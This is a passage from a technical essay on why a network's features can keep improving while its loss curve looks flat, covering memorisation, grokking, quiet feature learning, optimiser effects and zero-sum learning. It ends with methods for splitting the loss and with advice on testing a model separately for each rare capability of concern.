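One reason given for suppressing monosemantic neurons is that they support rote memory, while polysemantic neurons support reasoning. A neuron that becomes specialised late in training might detect a rare feature wherever it appears, or it might respond to one passage the network has memorised. Both kinds would fire rarely and have almost no effect on the aggregate loss, which makes them hard to tell apart.

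Henighan, Carter and colleagues examined the difference in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) by training the toy model on limited data. They used 10,000 features, each present in 0.1% of examples, so an average example contained about ten of them. The model had to compress each example into two numbers. With few training examples, it stored each example in its own direction, evenly spaced around a circle, while the directions of the underlying features looked disordered. With many examples, it stored five of the features as a pentagon and largely left out the rest. Between these extremes, adding data raised the loss on new examples before lowering it again.

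Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, tested what determines when models switch to general features. Changing the weight decay didn't move the switch, but changing the frequency of the features did. The switch came when the dataset contained each feature about ten times, though this pattern was less clear in models with more dimensions. It depends on the number of different examples rather than on repetition, since these models went through the whole dataset 50,000 times and still memorised it when it was small.

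Few of the rare features discussed so far come close to that limit. In 300 billion tokens, a one-in-a-million feature appears 300,000 times, and only a feature as rare as one token in 30 billion would appear just ten times. The figure of ten comes from a tiny model and may not apply to language models. Rare words also cluster, so many occurrences may give the network only one context to learn from.

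Repeating an example makes a model more likely to memorise it. When one example appeared two or three times in Jermyn's data, nothing changed, but with more copies the model began to store it alongside the general features. In a set of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times replaced one of the five general features. A much-copied passage in a language model's training data could similarly take space from a rare feature that would be useful in more places.

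These experiments give some reason to doubt that monosemantic neurons are mainly for memorising. Henighan and colleagues point out that using a separate neuron to memorise each passage would be extremely inefficient. Memorised passages never occur at the same time, so they can share neurons with almost no interference. The allocation model also supports this doubt, because a single passage has very little importance and should be far below the cutoff for a neuron of its own. But the toy model in the memorisation experiments has no ReLU on its compressed layer, so it shows how examples share dimensions and doesn't directly test neurons.

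Memorising single examples can also help a learner do well on new ones. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has argued that it may be necessary when data have a long tail of rare types. Suppose 10,000 rare types each make up one in 100,000 examples, and the training set has 100,000 examples. About 3,700 of these types will appear exactly once, and together they make up 3.7% of new examples. A learner that treats every one-off example as noise loses its chance of getting those new examples right. It can't tell in advance which one-off examples belong to a real type and which are flukes.

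By this argument, a memorised example and a rare feature can begin in the same way, and only new data can tell them apart. To classify a late neuron, researchers could test it on new texts about the same subject that share no long passages with the training data. The JavaScript neuron passes roughly this kind of test, since it picked out tens of thousands of different functions, far more than one memorised passage could explain. Recurrence across models is weaker evidence, because two models trained on the same much-copied passage could both develop a neuron for it. Researchers could also check the loss on tokens that contain the feature, which should fall on validation text as well as training text if the feature is general.

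## Other reasons why features improve while the loss is flat

A network that keeps learning rarer features should have a slowly declining loss, not a constant one. But small networks do reach real plateaus while their features improve, on tasks where every feature is common. A feature may be useless until the network has learned others that go with it. A general solution may form while a memorised one already fits the training data. Or the early layers may learn something that the later layers can't use yet. Any of these can produce features that form late without changing the loss, so researchers have to rule them out before they attribute late features to rarity.

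### Features that pay off only together

Consider adding two random binary numbers column by column. If *x_i* and *y_i* are the two bits in column *i*, and *c_i* is the carry from the columns before it, the bit to write down is

*z_i* = *x_i* ⊕ *y_i* ⊕ *c_i*

where ⊕ means that the result is 1 if the number of ones is odd. A network that knows the carry and one of the two bits still has to guess, because the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing both bits without the carry is hardly better, since the carry is 1 with probability ½ − 2^(−*i*), or 47% in the fifth column. The loss on *z_i* therefore stays near ln 2, or 0.69 nats, until the network has all three pieces.

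*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and several graph searches. Each model saw an example at most once, so it couldn't do well by memorising. On six of the tasks, the validation loss stayed flat or fell slowly as the training budget grew, then dropped quickly. For addition, it was roughly constant before it fell to almost zero. The loss also dropped similarly within individual training runs.

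To find out what the models learned while the loss was flat, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity, such as the carry, from the network's activity. For comparison, they ran the same probes on a network with random weights. The probes could predict carries in the early columns before the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues call features that appear before the drop "quiet" and those that appear during or after it "loud".

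They then tested whether the networks use the quiet features. If **x** is the network's activity and the probe computes **w** · **x** + *b*, they replaced **x** with the nearest point at which the probe is completely undecided:

**x*** = **x** − ((**w** · **x** + *b*) / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

| Task | Feature removed | Loss, intact | Loss, feature removed | Loss, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
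| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 16 bits | Bit of the first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Bit of the first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search | Queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

Removing a feature usually did far more damage than removing a random direction, so the networks use most of these features. However, a loss of 0.031 is much better than guessing, which suggests that the 16-bit network can recover most of the carry information in some other way. The low starting losses also show that these networks had already solved or nearly solved their tasks, so the test doesn't establish that the features in use at the end are the ones that formed during the plateau. Many quiet features became harder to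 read again after the drop, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models with the largest budgets may have switched to other representations.

Their explanation for the quiet period is that the tasks are all-or-nothing, so having some of the parts doesn't prevent errors. This fits well with the results on one task, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, where a plateau appeared for longer lists but not for lists of eight numbers.

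The ⊕ operation computes parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a purer version of the problem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The input is a string of *n* random bits, the label is the parity of *k* of them, and the network has to find out which *k* bits those are. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. A guess with two right positions and one wrong one has zero correlation with the label, just like a guess with all three wrong.

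Most of the networks Barak and colleagues tested learned the task after a long stretch with no visible progress, followed by a sharp drop in error. They found good evidence that training was not a random search that eventually got lucky, although it looks like one. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, yet none of a million training runs did. The time a run took also depended mostly on its starting weights, and much less on which random examples were used.

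What happens instead is that the gradient, averaged over examples, is slightly different for the relevant bits, and training gradually amplifies this difference. A simplified case shows why the loss doesn't reveal it. Suppose a network multiplies three weighted sums, each over its own third of the bits, and each third contains one relevant bit. If every relevant bit has weight *w*, the output's average correlation with the label is *w*³. Gradient steps that increase this correlation give

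d*w*/d*t* = *w*², so *w*(*t*) = *w*₀ / (1 − *w*₀*t*)

The weights on the irrelevant bits have zero gradient on average. Starting from *w*₀ = 0.01, the relevant weights grow tenfold in the first 90 units of time, but the correlation only reaches 0.001. In the next 9 units, the correlation rises to 1. Barak and colleagues prove that when an idealised network that also multiplies weighted sums is trained with extremely small steps, its error is at least 49% for almost all of the time before it succeeds, compared with 50% for guessing.

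The plateau depends on more than the task. In two of the tested settings, which used wider networks with a polynomial nonlinearity, the error fell steadily from the start.

Every relevant bit matters in every example here, so rarity doesn't cause the delay. But rarity can also lengthen such a delay, as in the artificial problem of Michaud and colleagues, where each subtask is a parity of three bits and the rarer subtasks generally had longer plateaus.

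### A general solution beneath a memorised one

"Grokking" is when a network fits its training examples early but gets unseen ones right only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained one case in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs and strong weight decay. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it got the rest right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

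When they took the finished network apart, they found that it represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. The score for each possible answer *c* is approximately

score(*c*) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(*w_k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *w_k* = 2π*k*/113

All the cosines peak at the correct answer, so they add up there and partly cancel elsewhere. The network relied on only five of the 56 possible frequencies, and this formula accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

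This gave the researchers two ways to follow the general solution during training. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the general solution would do alone. The excluded loss removes only those five, which does little harm while the network relies on memorization but more as the general solution takes over. Both measures changed steadily before the network's accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

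Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, the formation of the general circuit, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised solution. The sudden jump comes during the cleanup, after the general circuit has formed. Without regularisation such as weight decay, the network never grokked.

To compute these measures, the researchers had to know which five frequencies the finished network would use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, notes that progress measures usually come from analysing the finished mechanism and then looking back at earlier checkpoints. They are good for explaining a plateau afterwards, but less useful for detecting hidden progress during training.

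The training loss in grokking is often flat because it has almost reached zero. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's modular-addition experiments, however, it levels off at about 1.5 nats, even though the network gets every training pair right. A loss of 1.5 nats corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the right answer. If the other 30 possible answers share the rest equally, each gets about 2.6%, so the right answer is still by far the most likely.

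Weight decay keeps the loss from falling further. With steps of fixed length and a decay coefficient λ, the length of the output weights is at most about 1/λ, which is 5 in these runs. This limits the size of the scores and therefore the network's confidence. The training loss dipped to about 0.8, then rose before levelling off.

The hidden layer kept changing during the plateau. The share of the variation in its activity that depends only on the sum of the two numbers rose from about 2% to 12%. To check that this change was useful, the researchers repeatedly fitted a new output layer to the current hidden features, using only the training pairs and without installing it in the network. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 6,500 in every run. The network's own output first reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, so for more than 3,000 updates the hidden features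 supported much better answers than the network's own output.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the time window for this test before they started the 20 runs, which makes the result more convincing. Networks with three to five hidden layers met a similar standard in 117 of 120 runs, but none did when the researchers changed the prime to 23, doubled the width, or switched the hidden layers to a simpler kind of fixed-length step. The networks with simpler steps still learned the general solution, but their loss kept falling while they learned it. The flat loss is therefore more sensitive to the training settings than the feature learning is.

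In a one-block transformer, the training loss rose by a median of 33% while accuracy on unseen pairs was improving. The loss rose because a factor that multiplies the output was allowed to shrink slowly, which made the network less confident. When the factor was held fixed, the training loss fell during the improvement. The refit test was also less clear-cut here. An ordinary refitted readout lagged behind the network by a median of 1,200 updates, and only a readout restricted to the eight strongest frequencies got ahead of it, so a refit that finds nothing may be using the wrong kind of readout.

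### Early layers that learn before the output improves

In the experiments above, the network had already fitted its training data. Features can also improve before the loss has fallen at all, as they do in the student networks in *Awakening of the Buddha*. These networks start with very small weights and learn from a teacher that responds to only a few directions in its input.

The small weights explain why the loss barely moves. Suppose the student's output is ε times a perfect copy of the teacher's output, and the loss is 1 when the student outputs zero. The loss is then (1 − ε)², which is 0.998 if ε is 0.001. The loss has fallen by only 0.2%, even though the features are perfect and multiplying the output by 1,000 would solve the task.

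Refitting the readout reveals this kind of progress. For the teacher described earlier, the error of a refitted readout fell from 0.83 to 0.46 in the first 200 updates, before the student's own loss dropped. The refit rescales every feature to a standard size and limits the size of the readout's weights equally at every checkpoint, so a student can't get a better score just by having larger weights.

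The paper also proves a version of this for a related family of teachers. With high probability, the student's alignment score with the teacher rises by at least 0.5 during the plateau, and the refitted error falls by more than 0.399. The student's own loss falls afterwards. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, exact averages over all possible data and carefully chosen network sizes, and it doesn't estimate how much data a real network would need. But it uses ordinary gradient descent on all the weights, so this kind of plateau doesn't require an unusual optimiser.

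Other plateaus do come from the optimiser. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied an exact version of Muon, whose steps don't get smaller as the gradient does. Near a minimum, such an optimiser can step back and forth across it forever. In linear regression with steps of length η, under certain starting conditions, the loss is approximately

*L* ≈ μ₁η²/4 + Σ_{k≥2} μ_k *z_k*²

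Here μ_k is how much the inputs vary in direction *k*, with μ₁ the largest, and *z_k* is the remaining error in that direction. The error in the first direction jumps between about η/2 and −η/2, which produces the constant term. Each of the other errors shrinks because every step multiplies it by roughly 1 − 2μ_k/μ₁.

For example, when η = 0.3, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 0.001 and the initial error in the second direction is 1, the constant term is 0.0225 and the second direction adds only 0.001. Over 500 steps, the error in that direction falls by 63%, but the loss falls by less than 4%.

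This partly overlaps with the rarity explanation. An input feature present in a small fraction *q* of examples has variance roughly proportional to *q*, so the slow directions could well be rare features. The optimiser adds the constant term that hides them. Halving the step length cuts this term to a quarter, so if this is the cause, a smaller learning rate should lower the plateau.

Kumar's most direct causal test uses deep networks whose first layer takes large steps of this kind. With all the later layers frozen, the loss, averaged over pairs of successive steps, stayed within 5% in almost all runs. Meanwhile, the match between the network's most important input directions and the teacher's, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.38 to 0.53. This held for networks of 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers. When the eight-layer network's later layers also trained, with smaller steps, the loss fell by 8 to 14%.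 Freezing the later layers partway through a run started a plateau, which ended when they were unfrozen.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves, because changing the suspected cause changed the plateau. But freezing the later layers isn't enough to produce a plateau, since the loss fell when the first layer was trained with gradient descent or Adam instead. In the deep networks, momentum and the approximation that Muon uses in practice also disrupted the pattern of features improving while the loss stayed flat. Someone who trains a deep network with standard Muon may therefore never see this effect.

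### Mice that kept learning after mastering a task

A similar question arises about animals that keep practising a task they have mastered. In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) reanalysed recordings from four mice that had learned to distinguish one target odour from hundreds of others. The mice responded almost perfectly after about eight days, but their training continued for another 18. During those 18 days, an earlier team recorded around 15 neurons per mouse each day in the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells.

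In three of the four mice, the responses to target and non-target odours became much more dissimilar. In one, the correlation between them went from −0.04 in the first three days of extra training to −0.49 in the last three. In the fourth mouse, it weakened from −0.18 to −0.11. Responses on the hardest trials also moved further from the boundary that best separated the two groups. Mice with more extra training tended to do better on new odours that shared an ingredient with the target.

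The researchers suggest that the cortex was increasing the margin between the two groups. In a neural network with two possible answers, increasing the margin lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is ln(1 + *e*^(−*m*)) when the correct answer's score leads by *m*, and keeps falling as *m* grows. To test this, they built a small network model of the task and replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, max(0, *C* − *m*), which is zero once the lead reaches *C*. The margin then stopped growing at about the time the training loss levelled off, and the late improvement on new odours disappeared.

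That test supports the explanation only for the model, and not for the mice. Nobody knows what loss the cortex minimises, if any. The recordings are observational and cover few neurons. What plateaued was the animals' accuracy, which is weaker evidence than a flat loss. The study is best read as a suggestive parallel.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause would produce different results when researchers remove the feature, refit the readout, test the model on unseen data or measure the loss on inputs that contain the feature.

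| Cause | Loss on inputs with the feature | Removing the feature | Refitting the readout | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is rare | Falls as the feature forms | Raises the loss on those inputs | Little extra gain | Improves on those inputs |
| It needs other features | Flat, then drops | Little effect until the drop | Little gain until the others exist | Improves at the drop |
| A general solution forms beneath a memorised one | Flat on training inputs | Matters more as the general solution takes over | Can beat the network early | Improves while training loss is flat |
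| Later layers can't use it yet | Flat at first | Little effect at first | Large gain | Refit improves before the network |

The loss on held-out inputs that contain the feature tests for rarity, so it is the natural first measurement. If that loss stays flat, a refitted readout can show whether the information is already available to the later layers. The readout needs separate data for fitting and testing, because a flexible one can memorise the examples it was fitted on.

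If refitting doesn't help either, the feature may lower the loss only once other features have formed. Researchers can check this by removing it at a series of checkpoints, not just from the finished network. They can also remove features in pairs. In the addition example, removing either the carry or one of the input bits reduces the network to chance, so removing both raises the loss no more than removing one. For two rare features that act on different tokens, the increases in loss add up.

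More than one cause can apply to the same feature. For example, a feature might be rare and also useful only in combination with another feature. The loss on the relevant tokens would then stay flat for a long time before dropping, and neither stage would be visible in the aggregate loss.

### From small tasks to language models

In most of these experiments, the loss depends entirely on one skill, so a delay in learning that skill flattens the whole curve. A language model's loss averages over many skills. If the model is stuck on one of them, the loss stays constant on tokens that depend on that skill but keeps falling on other tokens. Such delays could therefore be common in language models without producing a plateau in the aggregate loss.

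Grokking is probably the explanation that applies least to language models. It depends on training on a small set of examples thousands of times, whereas a language model may see most of its training text only once or a few times. Memorisation can't give the model a low loss on text it hasn't seen before. The exception is passages that are repeated many times in the training text, where a memorised solution could hide a more general one.

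The verb-agreement example from He and colleagues suggests that the output of a real language model can also lag behind its earlier layers. But the example comes from the first 1% of training, so it doesn't show that the same lag hides features later on. Kumar describes it as an open question whether measures like his would be informative for practical Muon training at scale, and his results for transformers are still limited.

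The work of Naidu and colleagues comes closest to ordinary language model training, because their transformers predict the next token and never see an example twice. The main difference is in the tasks, since partial knowledge usually lowers the loss in ordinary text. For example, a model that can tell that the next word is a surname, but not which one, has a lower loss than a model that can't. In arithmetic, code and other text where a nearly right answer is still wrong, the loss is more likely to stay flat for a long time until the model learns a missing piece.

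## How to read a training curve

The aggregate loss is too noisy to show whether a network has learned one particular rare feature. An average over *n* independent tokens has a standard error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on individual tokens. In the earlier illustration, with a σ of 3 nats and 10 million validation tokens, the standard error was nearly 500 times the effect of a one-in-a-million feature that saves 2 nats per occurrence. Those tokens contain only about ten occurrences of the feature. The validation set would need about 9 trillion tokens for the effect to reach twice the standard error.

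Testing only the tokens where the feature is present makes the problem easy:

| Measurement | Expected change (nats) | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 10 million random tokens | 0.000002 | 0.00095 |
| Change between two checkpoints on the same 10 million tokens | 0.000002 | 0.000095 |
| Loss on 10 occurrences of the feature | 2 | 0.95 |
| Loss on 1,000 occurrences of the feature | 2 | 0.095 |

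Comparing two checkpoints on the same tokens reduces the noise because tokens that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. If the two losses have correlation ρ, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.3 nats when ρ is 0.995. The standard error is then ten times smaller, but still nearly 50 times the feature's effect.

A targeted test also needs a control, because other changes in the network affect the same tokens. For example, the loss on a rare surname may fall because the network has become better at predicting news reports in general. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the change in loss on similar tokens without the feature, such as other surnames in the same kind of report.

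They also need occurrences from many documents. If each document contains *m* occurrences whose losses have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 50 documents of 20 occurrences each and an *r* of 0.3, the standard error rises from 0.1 to about 0.25 nats. A saving of 2 nats could still be distinguished from noise, but one of 0.3 nats could not.

### Splitting the average

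Researchers who aren't looking for a particular feature can split the validation loss into several curves. The simplest way is to group words by how often they occur in the training data. Chung and Kim (2025) used such a split in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* to study the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Enlarging its vocabulary from about 24,000 to 196,000 tokens lowered the overall loss from 3.179 to 3.136 nats but raised the loss on the 20,000 rarest words from 11.18 to 13.40 nats.

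The overall loss fell because the 2,500 most common words became easier to predict. These words make up about 74% of the text and account for nearly 75% of the total loss. Chung and Kim found the same pattern in a larger model and with more training data. They compared finished models, so their results show that the average loss can fall while the loss on rare words rises, but not how often this happens late in training.

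A test of factual knowledge should sort facts by how often the subject and object appear together rather than by word frequency, because two common names may hardly ever appear together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes research by Merullo and colleagues in which language models formed a linear representation of a factual relation only when its subjects and objects had appeared together often enough.

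Splitting the loss by domain can reveal that a model is getting worse at one kind of text. Suppose code makes up 10% of the data and its loss rises by 0.2 nats, while the loss on everything else falls by 0.03. The average loss still falls by 0.007 nats. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) raises this concern about an experimental language model whose second-stage training data was only about 10% code. Lower training loss went with better scores on other tasks in the first stage, but with worse scores in the second. The report suggests that a mismatch between the training data and the tasks may be the cause.

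Both of these splits require researchers to choose the groups in advance. The POLCA method of Kangaslahti and colleagues, described earlier, finds the groups automatically. For an example *x*, it divides the change in loss between two checkpoints among directions *b* in weight space:

*L*(*x*, θ_{t+1}) − *L*(*x*, θ_t) ≈ Σ_b (*b* · ∇*L*(*x*, θ_t)) (*b* · (θ_{t+1} − θ_t))

The method corrects for curvature and chooses directions in which the loss has high curvature. It then sums each direction's contributions over time and groups tokens with similar histories.

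In a test on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, the average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. With POLCA, 35.5% of the groups of tokens had a breakthrough after that point, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. POLCA also found a group in which 97% of the tokens involved carrying a digit, compared with 51% in the best group from the ordinary curves.

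These hidden breakthroughs are limited evidence of late learning. A token's actual loss may not fall sharply during a breakthrough in one direction, because changes in other directions can offset it. The researchers also discarded directions that raised the average loss and, for each remaining direction, discarded the tokens whose loss it raised. And carrying isn't rare, since roughly half of the digit positions in random sums need it.

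In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups with a clear grammatical pattern in 22 of the 26 directions that remained after filtering. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. But the analysis covered only 12,600 tokens, which have about a 1% chance of including a feature that occurs once per million tokens. Automatic grouping can reveal unexpected skills, but only if the sample contains enough examples of them. It also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and the researchers have tried it only on small models.

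### When gains on some tokens cancel losses on others

Along one direction in weight space, the Wikipedia model's loss fell for noun phrases that rename something and rose for similar-looking phrases such as list items. If opposing changes like these happen throughout the network, the average loss can flatten while individual predictions are still changing a lot.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, argue that this is the main reason why loss curves bend early in training. They call it zero-sum learning. Let Δℓ_i be the change in loss on token *i* between two checkpoints, *M* the average size of these changes, and *D* the share that cancels out:

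*M* = (1/*n*) Σ_i |Δℓ_i|, *D* = 1 − |Σ_i Δℓ_i| / Σ_i |Δℓ_i|, |Δ*L*| = *M*(1 − *D*)

If the loss falls by 0.5 nats on one token and rises by 0.4 on another, the average size of the change is 0.45 nats, but 89% of it cancels and the mean loss falls by only 0.05.

The researchers trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and also examined two larger OLMo models. The loss curves bent at around steps 3,700 to 6,000. As a curve bent, *M* fell from about 0.75 to 0.5 nats, which alone would slow the improvement by a factor of 1.5. *D* rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of 10.

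This is good evidence against explaining the early bend by rarity alone. If only rare features were still forming, most tokens would hardly change and *M* would fall much further. However, *D* also includes random fluctuations. If each token's loss moves up and down by half a nat between checkpoints while slowly falling, nearly all the movement cancels, even though improvement on one token doesn't make another worse. Mircea and colleagues found less cancellation between checkpoints that were further apart, as one would expect if some of the cancellation comes from short-lived fluctuations.

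They also found that the gradients of different tokens increasingly opposed each other. This is weaker evidence about why the curve flattened. Whatever the cause, when small changes in the weights no longer affect the average loss, the average gradient is close to zero, so the individual gradients must cancel.

Wang, Yang and colleagues offer a different account of the slowdown. If *p*(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, and *g* is the typical shape of a token's improvement around that time, the rate at which the aggregate loss falls is approximately

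−d*L*/d*t* ≈ ∫ *p*(τ) *g*(*t* − τ) dτ

On this account, the curve flattens because fewer tokens are making their main improvement at any one time. The formula closely matched the measured rate in models with up to 6 billion parameters. The fitted curves smooth out fluctuations and allow a token's loss to rise, so the match doesn't rule out cancellation. But it suggests that much of the token-by-token movement has little to do with the long-term trend.

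The loss on a token may also fall again after rising. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) selected tokens whose loss was rising in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In larger models, the loss on those tokens rose and then fell.

Neither account shows whether rare features are forming late in training. To find out, researchers could calculate *M* and *D* separately for common and rare tokens. Large, lasting improvements on rare tokens and small changes on common ones would support the rarity explanation. If changes on common tokens were still large but mostly cancelled out, zero-sum learning would explain more of the flattening.

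### Axes, schedules and repeated data

The choice of axes can make the same run look finished or unfinished. On a logarithmic step axis from 1 to 143,000, the second half of training takes up 6% of the width, so a change that lasts 20,000 steps near the end will look sudden. A linear axis gives late training more room, but the steep early drop usually sets the vertical scale, which makes later changes look small. Plotting the second half separately, with error bars, avoids both problems.

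A logarithmic loss axis has its own trap. If the loss is *L* = *E* + *At*^(−α), where *E* is its floor, the slope on two logarithmic axes is

d ln *L* / d ln *t* = −α (*L* − *E*)/*L*

With a loss of 2.9 nats and a floor of 1.9, the slope is only about a third of α. Subtracting the floor would restore the straight line, but nobody knows the exact floor for real text, and a wrong guess bends the line. Mircea and colleagues fit a slope of 0.034 for OLMo-1B after the bend, so doubling the number of steps lowers its total loss by about 2.3%. That figure alone doesn't show how close the model is to its floor.

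A learning rate that is too high or too low can also produce a flat stretch. At a high constant rate, the weights may keep overshooting their targets, as in Kumar's linear-regression example. At a rate close to zero, they hardly move. Researchers can tell these cases apart by training two copies of a checkpoint, one at the current rate and one at a lower rate. If the loss soon falls in the second copy, overshooting was probably hiding progress. If the rate is already near zero, researchers can raise it and then lower it again.

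A checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a finished shorter run on the same amount of text. The learning rate is usually still high in the middle of a long run, so the checkpoint's loss may be higher.

Training loss estimates performance on unseen text only during the first pass through the data, when each batch contains new text. On later passes, the loss can fall because the model is memorising. For example, a feature that occurs once per million tokens appears about 200 times in a dataset of 200 million tokens. Ten passes give the model about 2,000 exposures to the feature, but in the same 200 contexts. Testing whether the model has learned the feature therefore requires text it has not seen.

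When data is limited, progress can also seem to stop partly because of the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), larger models did little better than smaller ones when trained on only 200 million tokens with the standard method. With more regularisation, validation loss and benchmark accuracy both improved smoothly with size.

### Equal loss with different abilities

Two models with the same loss can have features of different quality. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They trained models to fill in missing tokens in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then tested the features by training simple classifiers on them for other tasks, such as identifying a hidden grammatical category.

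Accuracy on these tasks kept rising after the loss had levelled off, by 1.6% for an artificial grammar and 4.0% for a simpler artificial language. In another experiment, a model trained to keep its loss low but perform poorly on other tasks had a loss of 3.206 nats, compared with 3.204 for an ordinary model. Its accuracy on one task was 83.1%, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary model. A lookup table of the exact probabilities had the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats, and only 71.2% accuracy.

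Liu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to noise from the random choice of training examples. This noise continues even at the lowest possible loss, and they prove that it slowly moves the weights toward flatter regions, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. Flatter models did better on the other tasks. This explanation doesn't require rare features, so it is another possible reason why features improve while the loss curve is flat. They could study the effect only on simplified text, because getting a model this close to the minimum loss on real text would take too much computation.

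Later studies find that loss predicts average ability well when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models with equal loss had the same abilities even when they differed in size, architecture and tokenizer. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), one curve related validation loss to performance for models of several sizes trained with different ways of stretching limited data.

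The relationship between loss and ability is weaker when the data differ or the models receive further training. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) finds that open models with the same validation loss differ in their abilities, and proposes giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with different weight decays. The version with a weight decay of 0.1 had the lowest loss, 2.609 nats. The versions with 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but performed noticeably better after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task.

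A close match between loss and benchmark scores is weak evidence about rare abilities. Chung and Kim found that the 2,500 most common words also make up about 75% of the tokens in widely used benchmarks, so averaging over these benchmarks can hide the same rare skills as averaging the loss. Performance on individual tasks is also less predictable than average performance, and *Small-Scale Experiments* cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

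### When more training makes a model worse

Stopping training once the loss has nearly stopped falling saves computation and may also leave a model that is easier to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). The later checkpoint was better before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning to follow instructions, it did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

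The researchers then trained much smaller models for different lengths of time, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. Beyond some point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further training. They didn't see the effect in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens, so the results don't establish a general limit on training length.

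The direct cause of the fragility may be the falling learning rate rather than the amount of text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) report evidence for this link in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the learning rate stayed constant for most of training and then dropped. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped when the rate dropped, and so did the change in the model's internal features. The researchers say this evidence is correlational. A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning also reduced forgetting. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a more drastic remedy, leaving out the decrease, in models with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens.

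Fragility can't explain every decline. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trained models on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. As one model's training loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949, its accuracy on other tasks fell from 52.98% to 51.71%. The researchers measured that accuracy by keeping the model's features fixed and training only a readout, so the features themselves had become less useful for those tasks.

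None of these experiments compares rare features with common ones. A longer run could add rare knowledge but also make the model more fragile, and fine-tuning might then erase some of that knowledge. Someone who needs it should test checkpoints for it before and after fine-tuning, because aggregate loss and average benchmark scores aren't enough to decide when to stop training.

### Testing for a rare capability or behaviour

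The same arithmetic applies to capabilities that developers or regulators worry about. If only one token in a million requires a dangerous skill, a model could learn the skill without any visible change in its loss. This is an inference. Researchers have observed predictions of rare words getting worse while the average improved, and small networks improving while their loss curves stayed flat, but none of this work documents a large model acquiring a dangerous capability that way. Even so, a smooth or flat loss curve is not evidence that a model lacks such a capability.

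Overseers therefore need a separate test for each capability they care about, with enough examples to detect it and similar examples that don't require it. Measuring the loss on correct answers can reveal progress before the model gets whole answers right. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* uses this approach for mathematics and programming problems on which smaller models score close to chance. This loss can also stay flat when a partly correct answer is no easier to predict than a wrong one, as in the arithmetic tasks of Naidu and colleagues. In that case, progress measures and refitted readouts may help.

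One good score doesn't establish that a capability has appeared. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) examines fluctuating scores across the checkpoints of seven models with up to 13 billion parameters. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints helps separate a lasting change from a fluctuation. Testing many skills also requires a strict threshold. With 1,000 skills and no real changes, about 23 would appear to improve by more than two standard errors by chance.

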